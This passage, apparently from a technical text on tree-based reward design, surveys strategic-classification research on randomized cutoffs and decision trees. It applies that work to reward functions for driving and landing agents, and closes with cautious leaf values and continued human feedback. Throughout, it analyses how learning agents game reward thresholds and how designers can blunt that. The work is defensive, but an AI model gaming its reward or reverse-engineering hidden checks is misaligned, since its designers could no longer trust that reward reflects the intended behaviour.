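Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give a small example in which a randomized rule is more accurate than any fixed cutoff. Half of the applicants have a score of 1 and are unqualified, and half have a score of 2 and are qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's utility, and raising a score from 1 to 2 subtracts 0.5. If the rule accepts only a score of 2, every unqualified applicant raises their score to 2. Any fixed rule therefore accepts everyone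 or no one, so it is right half the time.

Now suppose the rule always accepts a score of 2 and accepts a score of 1 with probability 0.5. Raising a score improves the chance of acceptance by 0.5 and costs 0.5, so nobody does it. The rule correctly classifies all the qualified applicants and half of the others, or 75% in total.

A fixed cutoff can do better if there is room to raise it. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, scores run from 1 to 100, people with at least 50 are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. A cutoff of 52 sorts everyone correctly, because someone with 49 gains nothing by going up to 52. But qualified people with 50 or 51 have to raise their scores to be accepted. Braverman and Garg subtract the cost of such changes from accuracy and call the result efficiency. Under mild assumptions about costs, they prove that some rule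 with the highest possible efficiency raises the chance of acceptance so slowly as scores increase that nobody gains by changing their score.

For the following car, this would mean a reward that never rises by more than 1 per metre. The soft split with a steepness below 0.4 meets this condition, and it made the car ignore the rule. In the theorem's setting, that would be a success, because changing a test score doesn't make anyone more qualified. For the car it is a failure, because dropping back really does make it safer. Randomness and soft slopes discourage honest effort as well as gaming, so they suit cutoffs where agents mostly change the measurement rather than what it measures.

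The rule-maker also has to stick to the random rule, even though it could decide more accurately with a sharp cutoff once nobody is gaming the scores. Braverman and Garg prove that the rule-maker has this incentive to switch whenever a random rule beats every fixed one. A reward program follows its formula automatically during training, but the team that later decides which agents to release may prefer a plain pass mark, and agents trained against that mark would bunch again.

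*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) later extended the idea from cutoffs on one score to decision trees. The decision-maker announces two trees and picks one at random for each decision. Both trees should be accurate but open to gaming in different ways, so that a person who is able to satisfy one can't satisfy both. On three datasets on credit, card fraud and housing, the best pair was 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree. This gain appeared only when gaming was moderately difficult, because nobody gamed the trees when it was very hard and everyone satisfied both when it was very easy. Using more than two trees added little.

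They also tested whether keeping the tree secret helps. When people acted alone, a single hidden tree did at least as well as the random pair. On the fraud data, people who pooled their observations of the hidden tree's decisions needed fewer than 100 to eliminate its advantage. The pair kept its advantage even when everyone knew both trees. A learning agent sees thousands of rewards in a single run, so hiding a fixed reward tree from it would protect the designer only briefly.

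Randomness helps less when the rule-maker is still learning the right rule from people who adapt to it. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, study this case with an adversary choosing the people. They prove that over a long enough run, random methods cannot improve on the known minimum number of mistakes for fixed methods by more than a constant factor. They also cite an earlier result that hiding each draw can be worse than revealing it, since the excess mistakes may then keep growing in proportion to the number of decisions. A designer with a finished reward function is closer to Geary and Gouk's rule-maker, who has already chosen its trees and knows how hard gaming is.

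### Cautious values and continued feedback

These repairs take the leaf values as given. If a leaf's high value rests on one lucky drive, the designer can pull it towards a safer number:

cautious value = (n · r + n₀ · r₀) / (n + n₀)

Here r is the leaf's estimated reward, n is the number of drives behind it, r₀ is the fallback value and n₀ sets the strength of the pull toward r₀. Suppose the fallback is 0.47, the average over all steps in the earlier three-drive example, and n₀ = 5. A leaf with a value of 1.0 from one drive drops to 0.56. A leaf with a value of 0.88 from 40 drives drops only to 0.83, so the leaf with more data now ranks higher.

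The correction also gives the agent less reason to repeat a rare success that was genuine. It misses any leaf that has plenty of data in one corner and none elsewhere. The designer has to split such a leaf at the edge of the data and give the empty part the fallback value.

Bewley and Lecue instead use uncertainty to choose which pairs of trajectories people compare. Their program adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each trajectory's estimated return and favours pairs for which the sum is high. People therefore spend more time judging behaviour that the tree may be overrating, and their answers bring the values down. The method misses leaves filled by a single trajectory, because their standard deviation is zero, but counting the trajectories in each leaf would fix this.

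Continued feedback can also correct borders and add missing tests. In LunarLander, for example, the tree penalised fast descents after a later round of comparisons. However, a person has to stay available during training, and the agent has to keep adapting to a changing reward. Feedback also depends on what people can see. A viewer will notice a craft hitting the ground, but may not notice that a car at motorway speed is 30 m behind another when it should be 45 m.
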